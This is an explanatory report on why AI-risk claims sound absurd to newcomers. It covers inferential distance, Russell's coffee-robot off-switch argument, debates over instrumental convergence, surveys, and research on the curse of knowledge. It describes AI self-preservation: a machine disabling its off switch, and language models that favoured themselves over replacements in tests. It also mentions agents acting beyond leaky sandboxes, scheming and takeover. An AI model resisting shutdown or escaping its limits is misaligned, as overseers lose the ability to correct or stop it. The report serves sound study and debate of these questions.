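# Inferential distance in AI safety debates: why claims that sound absurd can make sense after long discussion, and how to judge them

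## Claims about AI that sound absurd, and who makes them

Some of the best-known claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sound ridiculous to newcomers, who may take them for science fiction or a joke. One is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and "everyone" means every person on Earth. Another claim is that even a less capable AI with a harmless task, such as fetching coffee, might resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

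Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI, every human being will die. They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." People dispute how much the title asserts, but it is clearly conditional and gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can still escape by not building a superintelligence.

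The claim about the off switch comes from a more conventional source. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in June 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Russell wrote that a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch anything once it is off. He was worried about a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want, and he called Hollywood's theory of evil machines "just silly".

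Such a machine is usually called *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A machine can be misaligned without being malicious or very intelligent. For example, a social network is misaligned in a small way if it selects posts to maximise clicks when its owners wanted satisfied users. Its owners can change the setting once they notice. The concern about a superintelligent machine is that it might be able to stop its owners from changing it. Russell thought that researchers could solve the problem by building machines that are uncertain about what humans value and learn it by watching human choices. In 2016 he judged that this looked feasible but not easy.

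### The concerned, the sceptics and people in between

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A person can therefore fear an existential catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control to machines, without expecting anyone to be killed. In this report, *the concerned* are people who think AI is fairly likely to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and *the sceptics* are people who think this is very unlikely.

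Among people worried about AI, Yudkowsky and Soares hold some of the most extreme views. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. People who share these worries disagree about how to express them. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a split between incrementalists, who want a cautious message that keeps academia, industry and government listening, and MIRI, which bets that the public will respond to a blunt one. Each side believes what it says and also thinks its message is better publicity.

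The most prominent sceptic is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of the company AMI Labs. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded". At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also argued there that no AI with superhuman powers will appear all at once, because progress comes gradually and in many fields, and that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

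LeCun's credentials are as good as anyone's. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. El Destape's *Está delirando* notes that he disagrees with other leading figures in the field about extinction risk, so an outsider who decides to trust the experts still has to choose which ones to trust.

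They have also argued with each other directly. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece against fear of an AI takeover. It led to a long public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. ("Instrumental convergence" is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on.) Russell called the point about the coffee robot a simple mathematical observation. LeCun replied that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. Zador objected that attacking humans might solve the robot's problem in theory, but humans can retaliate and easier solutions exist. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed with Russell that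 one could easily build a misaligned coffee robot, but asked why anyone would.

Russell answered that people build such things all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. LeCun took this as evidence that companies correct bad objectives, while Russell took it as evidence that a powerful company had put the wrong objective into a system reaching billions of people. They agreed on the facts. They disagreed mostly about what engineers will do and how many mistakes they will get to correct, and less about whether a single-minded robot would have a reason to guard its switch.

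Many people don't fit neatly into either camp. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, dismisses extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy but lists AI among the causes of real harm. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also defends Coxon against smears and sorts the warnings into parts that are true, parts that are speculative and parts outside Coxon's expertise. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, endorsed the Yudkowsky and Soares book despite being sceptical that the present course leads to extinction. Shanahan allows that this doubt may be a failure of imagination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at Oxford that the probability of AI wiping out humanity is still above zero, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial.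 Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. Taken alone, that remark does not place Clark in either camp, because it is consistent with both a tiny probability and a high one.

Financial interests on both sides make these claims harder to judge. Critics of Anthropic, some of them close to the Trump administration, accuse it of spreading alarm to justify strict rules that would favour it in the market. LeCun, who runs a new AI company, likewise worries that large firms will shape regulation to protect themselves from newcomers.

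### How far apart expectations are

Insiders and the public differ measurably in what they expect AI to be able to do. In August 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic, and the company put mostly the same questions to its own staff, of whom 1,334 answered. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

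Anthropic staff and the US public hardly differ on what AI can do now, but they differ widely on what it will be able to do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that roughly a quarter of each group think today's AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, compared with no more than 2% of Anthropic staff.

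Staff and members of the public who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to reason alike about jobs, but they start from different beliefs about how capable AI will become.

Familiarity with AI explains some of why Anthropic staff start there. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to master at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it. The figure for Anthropic staff is 96%, so ordinary use does not explain the whole difference. Staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out, while more of the general public do manual or service work. People who expect AI to advance quickly also have more reason to take a job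 at an AI company. The survey cannot separate what staff have learned from what they believed when they arrived.

Anthropic also has a financial interest here, because it sells AI and the value of an AI company depends heavily on what people expect AI to do next. The 91% is good evidence of what its staff believe and much weaker evidence that they are right. The two samples also differed. A Korean summary of the study by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains that the public sample came from a voluntary online panel and was weighted to match the US population, whereas the staff poll was unweighted. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". These differences in method could not plausibly produce a gap of 52 percentage points. The public's view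 may be changing, however. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

The Pew Research Center (2025), which does not sell AI, found a related divide when it surveyed AI experts and US adults in 2024. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Insiders are therefore not necessarily concerned about AI, since a person may expect astonishing progress and look forward to it. The Anthropic survey measured expectations of AI's capability, but a person must also believe other things before the title of the Yudkowsky and Soares book starts to sound possible.

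### Degrees of belief, odds and evidence

Both camps talk in probabilities. A probability in this debate is a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. It is not a frequency counted over repeated trials, because this century happens only once. These numbers vary from person to person, but they can be checked over many forecasts. About 70% of the things a good forecaster calls 70% likely should happen.

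A danger can be very unlikely and still be worth worrying about. Summing up the 2019 exchange, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the misalignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to take even the remaining 0.1% risk. If failure meant the death of all eight billion people, that risk would amount to eight million deaths on average.

*Odds* are handier than probabilities for thinking about evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A probability of 50% gives even odds, 1 to 1.

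Evidence then changes the odds by multiplication. The multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a house has a fire on one night in 1,000, the odds of a fire on any given night are 1 to 999. Suppose its smoke alarm goes off on 95% of nights with a fire and, because of burnt toast or steam, on 1% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, which is 95. If the alarm sounds tonight, the odds of a fire rise to 95 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

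When the alarm goes off, the chance of a fire is about 9%, much lower than many people expect. In 100,000 nights, the house has 100 fires, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off falsely on 999 of the other 99,900 nights, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real. The alarm is strong evidence, since it makes a fire nearly ninety times as probable as before, but a fire was very improbable to begin with. A 9% chance is still high enough to make getting out of bed sensible.

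By the same arithmetic, an alarm that went off equally often with and without a fire would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it would not change the probability of a fire. Silence is also evidence. Its ratio is 5% to 99%, or about 1 to 20, so a quiet night makes a fire about twenty times less likely. A second alarm beside the first adds little evidence if both react to the same toast, and multiplying their ratios as though they were independent would badly overstate the danger.

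People can agree that something happened and still disagree about its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event would be if superintelligence were dangerous than if it were not. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, took unsupervised actions affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people saw this as a warning of things to come. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test such programs, and said the agents had done what their designers built them to do. That reply puts the ratio near 1, because careless engineering would produce such incidents whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous. Someone who thinks such incidents would be rarer if AI were easy to control will put the ratio higher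 and will be more worried by the same news.

Someone might laugh at the claim that an AI could resist being switched off, then find it quite reasonable after an evening of explanation. That change of mind is also an observation. Why does explanation so often have this effect, and how much more likely is it to do so if the claim is true than if it is false?

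## What inferential distance is

An explanation can change a person's mind just by giving them new ideas. *Inferential distance* is the number of concepts and reasoning steps a listener is missing between what they already accept and a speaker's conclusion. A *step* is one premise or inference in an argument, stated or unstated.

The distance depends on the listener as well as on the claim. An example from LessWrong, a web forum where people often use the term, is explaining the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of evolution would follow easily, because physicists already know what counts as evidence and why simple explanations deserve some preference. Someone with no background in science would need to learn those ideas first, and probably would not learn them all in a short conversation.

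A long inferential distance is not evidence for or against a conclusion, since quantum mechanics and astrological birth charts both take many steps to explain.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The term comes from Yudkowsky's October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which discusses why scientists have trouble explaining their work to the public. He argues that a clear explanation has to start from something the audience already accepts and lay out a path from there to the conclusion. Explainers who start too far along the path, he says, are just talking to themselves.

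His main example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned how often simple theories have succeeded, from Newton to Einstein. Other people find the remark only mildly interesting, since simple explanations have never helped them much with office politics or a broken car. They notice that the biologist treats it as decisive and conclude that the biologist is infatuated with a pet theory. The biologist concludes that they are idiots. Neither side has noticed that the listeners lack a reason to care about simplicity.

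A speaker who skips a step may therefore confuse the audience and also seem like a crank, because the audience hears a confident claim without any support. Telling the audience that they lack the background makes this worse, because it sounds condescending. Yudkowsky thinks that explainers often go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

A reader commenting on the essay argued that listeners can reasonably withhold belief until the speaker has laid out the steps, because people who accept conclusions without seeing the steps cannot tell sound claims from humbug. This is a fair point. Yudkowsky's advice to explainers still holds, but a listener who remains unconvinced after a bad explanation has not made a mistake.

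Yudkowsky also gives an evolutionary explanation for why people expect inferential distances to be short. Our ancestors, he writes, lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and everyone in a band had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why water is good to drink. Someone who made a claim with no obvious support there was probably lying or foolish.

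The essay cites no evidence for this story, and anthropology gives it mixed support at best. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* reports that adults among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania have a social universe of about a thousand people. That is far more than 200, although a thousand people who live in the same way might still know mostly the same things. Specialised knowledge is a bigger problem for the story. *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures* (Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen, 2021) analysed 547 ethnographic texts and found plenty of evidence that experts keep some knowledge to themselves, especially in medicine. A patient who takes a healer's secret remedy trusts a claim without knowing the steps behind it.

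However, traditional cultures include farmers and herders, and even living hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide to prehistory. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a study of foragers in the Philippines, points out that today's foragers may live mostly on land unsuitable for farming, and that they have important ties to neighbouring farmers and states. This makes the evolutionary account hard to confirm or refute. People might just as well learn to expect short inferential distances by growing up among others like themselves, and psychological experiments offer better-tested explanations of the habit.

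### Missing facts, rival beliefs, values and words

Someone who does not know where an oasis is lacks only one fact, and a single sentence can supply it. Inferential distance becomes a serious obstacle when the listener also lacks the concepts needed to understand the fact.

A listener may also hold a belief that rules the new one out. Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, imagines telling someone that apples grow on trees. If the listener has never heard of trees, the speaker can point to one and explain. If the listener insists that there are no trees and that the plant over there is an unusually large fern, the speaker has to change that belief first, which is usually much harder. More explanation may help in both cases, but missing steps are the whole problem only in the first.

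Disagreements over values can persist even when both sides understand every step of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes two guests who appeared separately on Lex Fridman's podcast. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not contest the measured reductions, but preferred real human interaction. Explaining Kuyda's reasoning to Huberman again would probably not help, because the two disagree about what is worth having.

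People can also talk past each other because they use the same word differently. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Someone who counts flaws this small may say that advanced AI will almost certainly be misaligned. Someone else may deny it because they take "misaligned" to mean indifferent to human survival, and both could be right.

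A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask the listener to explain the argument back. If they can do so to the speaker's satisfaction and still reject the argument, they have already crossed the inferential distance.

### The off-switch argument in steps

The claim that an AI might resist being switched off is a good example because the argument is short and both sides have discussed it for years. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version, arguing that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. Russell makes the same point with his example of a coffee robot. The full argument, including the steps that usually go unstated, is as follows.

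1. The machine plans toward a goal. It predicts the results of the actions open to it and picks the action that scores best for the goal.
2. A machine that is off cannot act, so being off usually prevents it from reaching the goal.
3. The machine's predictions cover its own off switch. It can foresee that someone might press the switch, and that certain actions would stop them.
4. Those actions raise its chance of reaching the goal, so it will pick one of them unless the cost is greater than the gain.
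5. Nothing so far depends on the goal being coffee or chess. Staying on would help with almost any goal.
6. Nothing so far requires fear or a will to live. The machine guards its switch for the same reason that it avoids spilling the coffee.

In the 2019 exchange with LeCun, Russell described the robot with a tiny mathematical model. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee, a person has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small that chance is, the best plan for getting coffee includes pressing the button.

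Some invented numbers show why this works and how easily it can fail. Suppose the robot always delivers the coffee unless someone switches it off, which has a 2% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 98% of the time. If it can disable the switch first with no downside, it succeeds every time, so a planner that scores only coffee delivery will disable the switch. But if tampering carries a 3% risk of breaking the robot, disabling the switch lowers the success rate to 97%, and the same planner leaves it alone. Even without that risk, the robot would leave the switch alone if its makers penalized tampering by more than 2% of the value of a delivered coffee.

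LeCun expects engineers to include safeguards like this penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, argued that there are too many caveats to write each one into a machine's objective. He also argued that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. The penalty in the example covers only one switch, and a capable machine might find other ways to stay on, such as talking people out of pressing the switch.

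Short versions of the argument usually leave out several other qualifications. LeCun pointed out that the robot's motive to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no such motive, although Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, calls such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. Being off also matters less if a better machine will take over the same task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models in tests often favoured themselves over a slightly better replacement, but less so as the replacement's advantage grew.

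Omohundro's list of things that would help with many goals includes staying on, acquiring resources, improving oneself and keeping one's goals unchanged. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis, where "instrumental" means useful as a means to something else. Many AI researchers do not know the term, so it is unsurprising if the idea is new to an outsider.

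### What outsiders lack and what sceptics reject

Almost everyone understands that a robot cannot fetch coffee while it is off. Outsiders more often don't know what engineers mean by a "goal", which is whatever the machine's planning scores highly and implies no wish or feeling. Without that definition, they cannot see how a machine that feels no fear could try to prevent people from switching it off.

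The objections Omohundro lists fit this diagnosis. Critics told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his argument applied only to evolved systems or only to emotional ones. They seem to have assumed that only creatures with instincts protect themselves. In Acton's terms, that assumption is a fern theory, a rival belief that people must give up before they can accept the new one.

Omohundro also reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood the chess robot without difficulty, whereas people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Inferential distance cannot fully explain such fierce resistance to a one-sentence argument. But Omohundro is describing his own critics, and some of them may have had a point. One of the shouted objections was "economics doesn't describe intelligence". His argument borrows its picture of a goal-driven machine from economic theory,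 and a person can understand that picture and still think it wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a calmer version of the objection, arguing that the usual scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, while living things have many values and must make trade-offs among them.

Sceptics who know the argument well usually accept that staying switched on would be useful to an AI, but deny that much follows from this. LeCun wrote of Russell's argument, "It's not that I don't understand it." *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* says that both sides make some good points, but that their exchange may disorient a newcomer because so much of it is confused.

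Thorstad's version of the sceptical case is easier to follow. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power (including the ability to stay switched on) would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The concerned need the third and strongest claim to support a forecast of catastrophe, and he thinks their leading arguments do not establish it.

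In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt requires great sacrifices and usually fails. Gallow then imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For every set of desires that favours one action over another, there is an equally likely set that favours the reverse. He concludes that we should give no better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival. He does find a bias toward keeping its desires unchanged and toward actions that leave it more choices later.

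However, real machines do not get their goals at random. People build them to do things, and a machine generally has to be running to do them. Gallow acknowledges that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task, but he sets the point aside. His result therefore counts more against the idea that instrumental convergence holds for all possible minds than against the modest claim about coffee robots.

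Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. Thorstad describes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which rests on counting options. In a simplified example, a machine that stays on can end up in room A or room B, while a machine that shuts down can only end up off. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The highest reward falls on one of the rooms in four of the six, so two-thirds of the assignments favour staying on.

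Thorstad objects by replacing the single "off" outcome with a place he calls Dreamland, which the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 1,000 different outcomes against the two rooms, the same counting puts the highest reward in Dreamland more than 99% of the time. Either engineers can make such machines safe by offering them a Dreamland, or counting outcomes reveals little about what a real machine would do. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion. His objection undermines the theorem as a forecast of behaviour, but not the simpler reasoning about a robot whose goal is already known to be coffee.

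Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the idea that agents with very different goals would seek power. But the idea may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Even then, Tarsney notes, the argument for catastrophe also requires that developers cannot be confident they have trained out the tendency before release, and that a superhuman AI seeking power would be catastrophic for humanity. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. A listener who accepts all six steps about the off switch has therefore accepted only one part of the case for an existential catastrophe.

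### How many steps people leave out

The off-switch argument is unusually tidy. Koçak and colleagues analysed 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, to see what arguments about AI look like in ordinary conversation. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the lists and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added unstated premises that the argument seemed to need.

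This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most of them resting on a single chain of reasoning. The median chain had 5 premises and the longest had 15. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly longer chains, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If pessimistic claims strike newcomers as much stranger than optimistic ones, such a small difference in length is unlikely to be the reason.

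About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest did not state. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about 40% of their definitions, 43% of their value judgements and a third of their causal claims. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, compared permanent safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He did not add that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Most programmers would supply that premise without noticing, but someone who has never written software might not.

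These figures are only an indirect measure of inferential distance, because they count all the premises in a speaker's argument and not just those that a particular listener lacks. When a model fills in a missing premise, it may also make the argument tidier than the speaker's own reasoning. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was reliable, but they worked from the summaries and could have missed errors in them. The guests also all appeared on one long-form podcast with the same host, so they may not argue as people do elsewhere.

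Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and had the models look for the premises on which each pair conflicted. They counted a disagreement as a *root* if settling the others would not resolve it. Causal claims made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, and value judgements only 11%. Current facts made up 19% of the roots, although they accounted for 39% of the premises.

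LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop a rogue one, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try. The models classed the last as a disagreement about facts, but it is at least partly a forecast, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Some pairs had never spoken to each other, and talking might have resolved part of their disagreement.

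## Why speakers and listeners underestimate the distance

Most of Fridman's guests probably did not leave out premises on purpose. Someone who has relied on a premise for years stops noticing that it is one, and can easily forget that other people have never heard it. Psychologists have measured several forms of this mistake since the 1980s, and have found that listeners make a similar one.

A public example came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic spread online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported a panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the probability of human extinction at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a public statement calling for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Insiders had been familiar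 with the idea for years, but it was new to many other people.

### The curse of knowledge

People find it hard to ignore what they know when they guess what someone else knows. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the *curse of knowledge* in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave one group of people past data on several companies and asked them to predict the companies' earnings in a later year. A second group also saw the actual earnings and had to estimate what the first group had predicted. Even though the second group were paid for accuracy, their estimates leaned towards the actual earnings. Trading in a market reduced this error by about half.

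The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. Newton asked "tappers" to pick a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap its rhythm on a table for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the tunes, but listeners recognised only 2.5% of the 120 tapped (The Pastor's Workshop, *Tappers and Listeners*). The tappers were singing the songs in their heads as they tapped (Progress Focused, *The illusion of transparency*, 2020), so they heard a melody where the listeners heard only knocks.

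Newton's dissertation never appeared in a journal, and most people know it from retellings, including one by Dale Griffin and Lee Ross in 1991. The experiment illustrates the effect well, but the twentyfold gap between expectation and result doesn't measure how badly people explain things in general, because tapping removes the melody, which is most of what makes a tune recognisable.

Evidence for the curse of knowledge goes well beyond the tapping experiment. Many laboratories have replicated a closely related effect, *hindsight bias*, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. But the curse of knowledge can be modest. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated a well-known experiment on how adults reason about other people's false beliefs, they found a much smaller effect than the original had reported.

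### Feeling understood

A speaker can also know exactly what the listener lacks and still misjudge how much has come across. Psychologists call one form of this the *illusion of transparency*, in which people overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking or feeling. In an experiment in *The illusion of transparency* (1998), Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec had people tell lies such as "I have met David Letterman" while an audience tried to pick out the one liar among five speakers. According to You Are Not So Smart's *The Illusion of Transparency* (2010), half of the liars thought the audience had caught them, but it had caught only a quarter. Random guessing would have caught a fifth.

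Gilovich and colleagues suggest that people start from how vividly they feel something and do not adjust enough for the fact that nobody else can feel it. They found the same pattern in other situations, and later experimenters found it in people who had just tasted an unpleasant drink.

Unlike a liar, someone explaining AI risk wants to be clear. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) studied both hiding and revealing information in negotiations. Negotiators who tried to conceal their preferences thought they had given away more than they had. Experienced negotiators who tried to reveal some of their preferences overestimated how much their partners had picked up. A third study found that the curse of knowledge could not fully explain these results.

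Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly studied something closer to ordinary explanation in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002). They gave speakers ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and asked them to convey one of the two meanings to a listener by how they said it. Speakers thought they had succeeded about 70% of the time. Listeners chose the right meaning about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The gap between belief and result is far smaller than in Newton's study, but listeners also did only slightly better than if they had guessed.

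### Listeners who think they understand

Listeners often don't notice that they have misunderstood, so they don't ask for clarification. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Becky Ka Ying Lau, Keysar and colleagues had native Mandarin speakers say ambiguous phrases to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how well the Americans understood them, even when they knew that the Americans did not speak the language. The Americans also thought they had understood much more than they had. The study extends Keysar and Henly's finding to a case where both sides had an obvious reason to doubt that they were communicating.

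People are similarly overconfident about how well they can explain things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked them to write a step-by-step account of how each device works and rate their understanding again. Most people found they could not give the account, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People judged their knowledge of film plots and procedures, such as baking biscuits, much more accurately.

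People who have watched films about robot uprisings may think they already know the case for worrying about AI, and reject the films' version of it. Someone who has nodded through an hour of explanation may feel just as sure that they followed it. Speakers can also overestimate their own understanding. They may have repeated for years that a superintelligence would escape human control without ever writing down how.

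The fall in ratings has replicated well, but a popular extension of it has not. An earlier experiment had suggested that trying to explain how a policy would work makes people's political views more moderate. In three replications with methods registered in advance, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) found that people again said they understood less after trying to explain, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Asking someone to spell out an argument is therefore a good way to find missing steps, but there is no particular reason to expect it to change their mind.

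### From tunes and sentences to long arguments

These experiments mostly used a single short message that the listener could not question. Conversation should help, because a listener can object or look puzzled, but it does not always help enough. *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication* (Vivian Chang and colleagues, 2010) studied trainee paediatricians handing over patients at the end of a shift. The doctors had the same training and a strong reason to be careful, yet 60% of the time the most important piece of information about a patient failed to get across, although the departing doctor believed it had.

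The problem is probably worse in longer arguments, where a listener who misses one step may be unable to follow the next, and a small misjudgement about each step can become a large one about the whole argument. Suppose a speaker thinks a listener has a 98% chance of following each step, when the true figure is 90%. For an argument of five steps, the median in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study, the speaker would expect the listener to follow the whole argument about 90% of the time, but the true figure would be about 59%. At fifteen steps, the figures would be 74% and 21%. The 98% and 90% are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody stops to ask a question.

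None of the experiments tested an argument of this kind, so they are better evidence that people in AI debates underestimate the distance than of how much they underestimate it. The experiments explain why people don't notice that an explanation has failed, but they give no reason to think that a listener who understood would agree.

### What explainers of AI risk have tried

People who explain AI risk for a living have reached similar conclusions by trial and error. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez worked for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of the most advanced AI, so this is a practitioner's report and not an experiment. About 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from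 using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's advice to go further back in an explanation and recommends replacing jargon with plain descriptions. For instance, an explainer should describe how developers train AI systems and why scheming might arise before telling someone that these systems can scheme. Some listeners assume that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme, and it helps to correct that assumption before they raise it.

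Listeners' unstated beliefs were also obstacles. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian answered that if a company were developing an unacceptably dangerous system, its board would stop it. Technical explanation would not have answered that objection, which has nothing to do with how AI works. When someone says only that a disaster "won't happen", García Martínez advises asking questions until they state the belief behind the answer.

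The report also describes how hard it is to tell whether a briefing has worked. Parliamentarians are polite and will not call an argument stupid, so García Martínez counts their actions rather than their compliments. One in three of the lawmakers publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges a risk of extinction. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, so explainers can evidently overestimate listeners' resistance as well as their understanding.

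It is harder to say what persuaded that third. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of famous signatories, because lawmakers are likely to doubt the claim if it comes only from a campaigner. The list gives them a reason to listen, but it does not supply any of the missing steps in the argument, and some lawmakers may have signed mainly because of the names. The lawmakers had also already agreed to a meeting, and no comparison group heard a different pitch.

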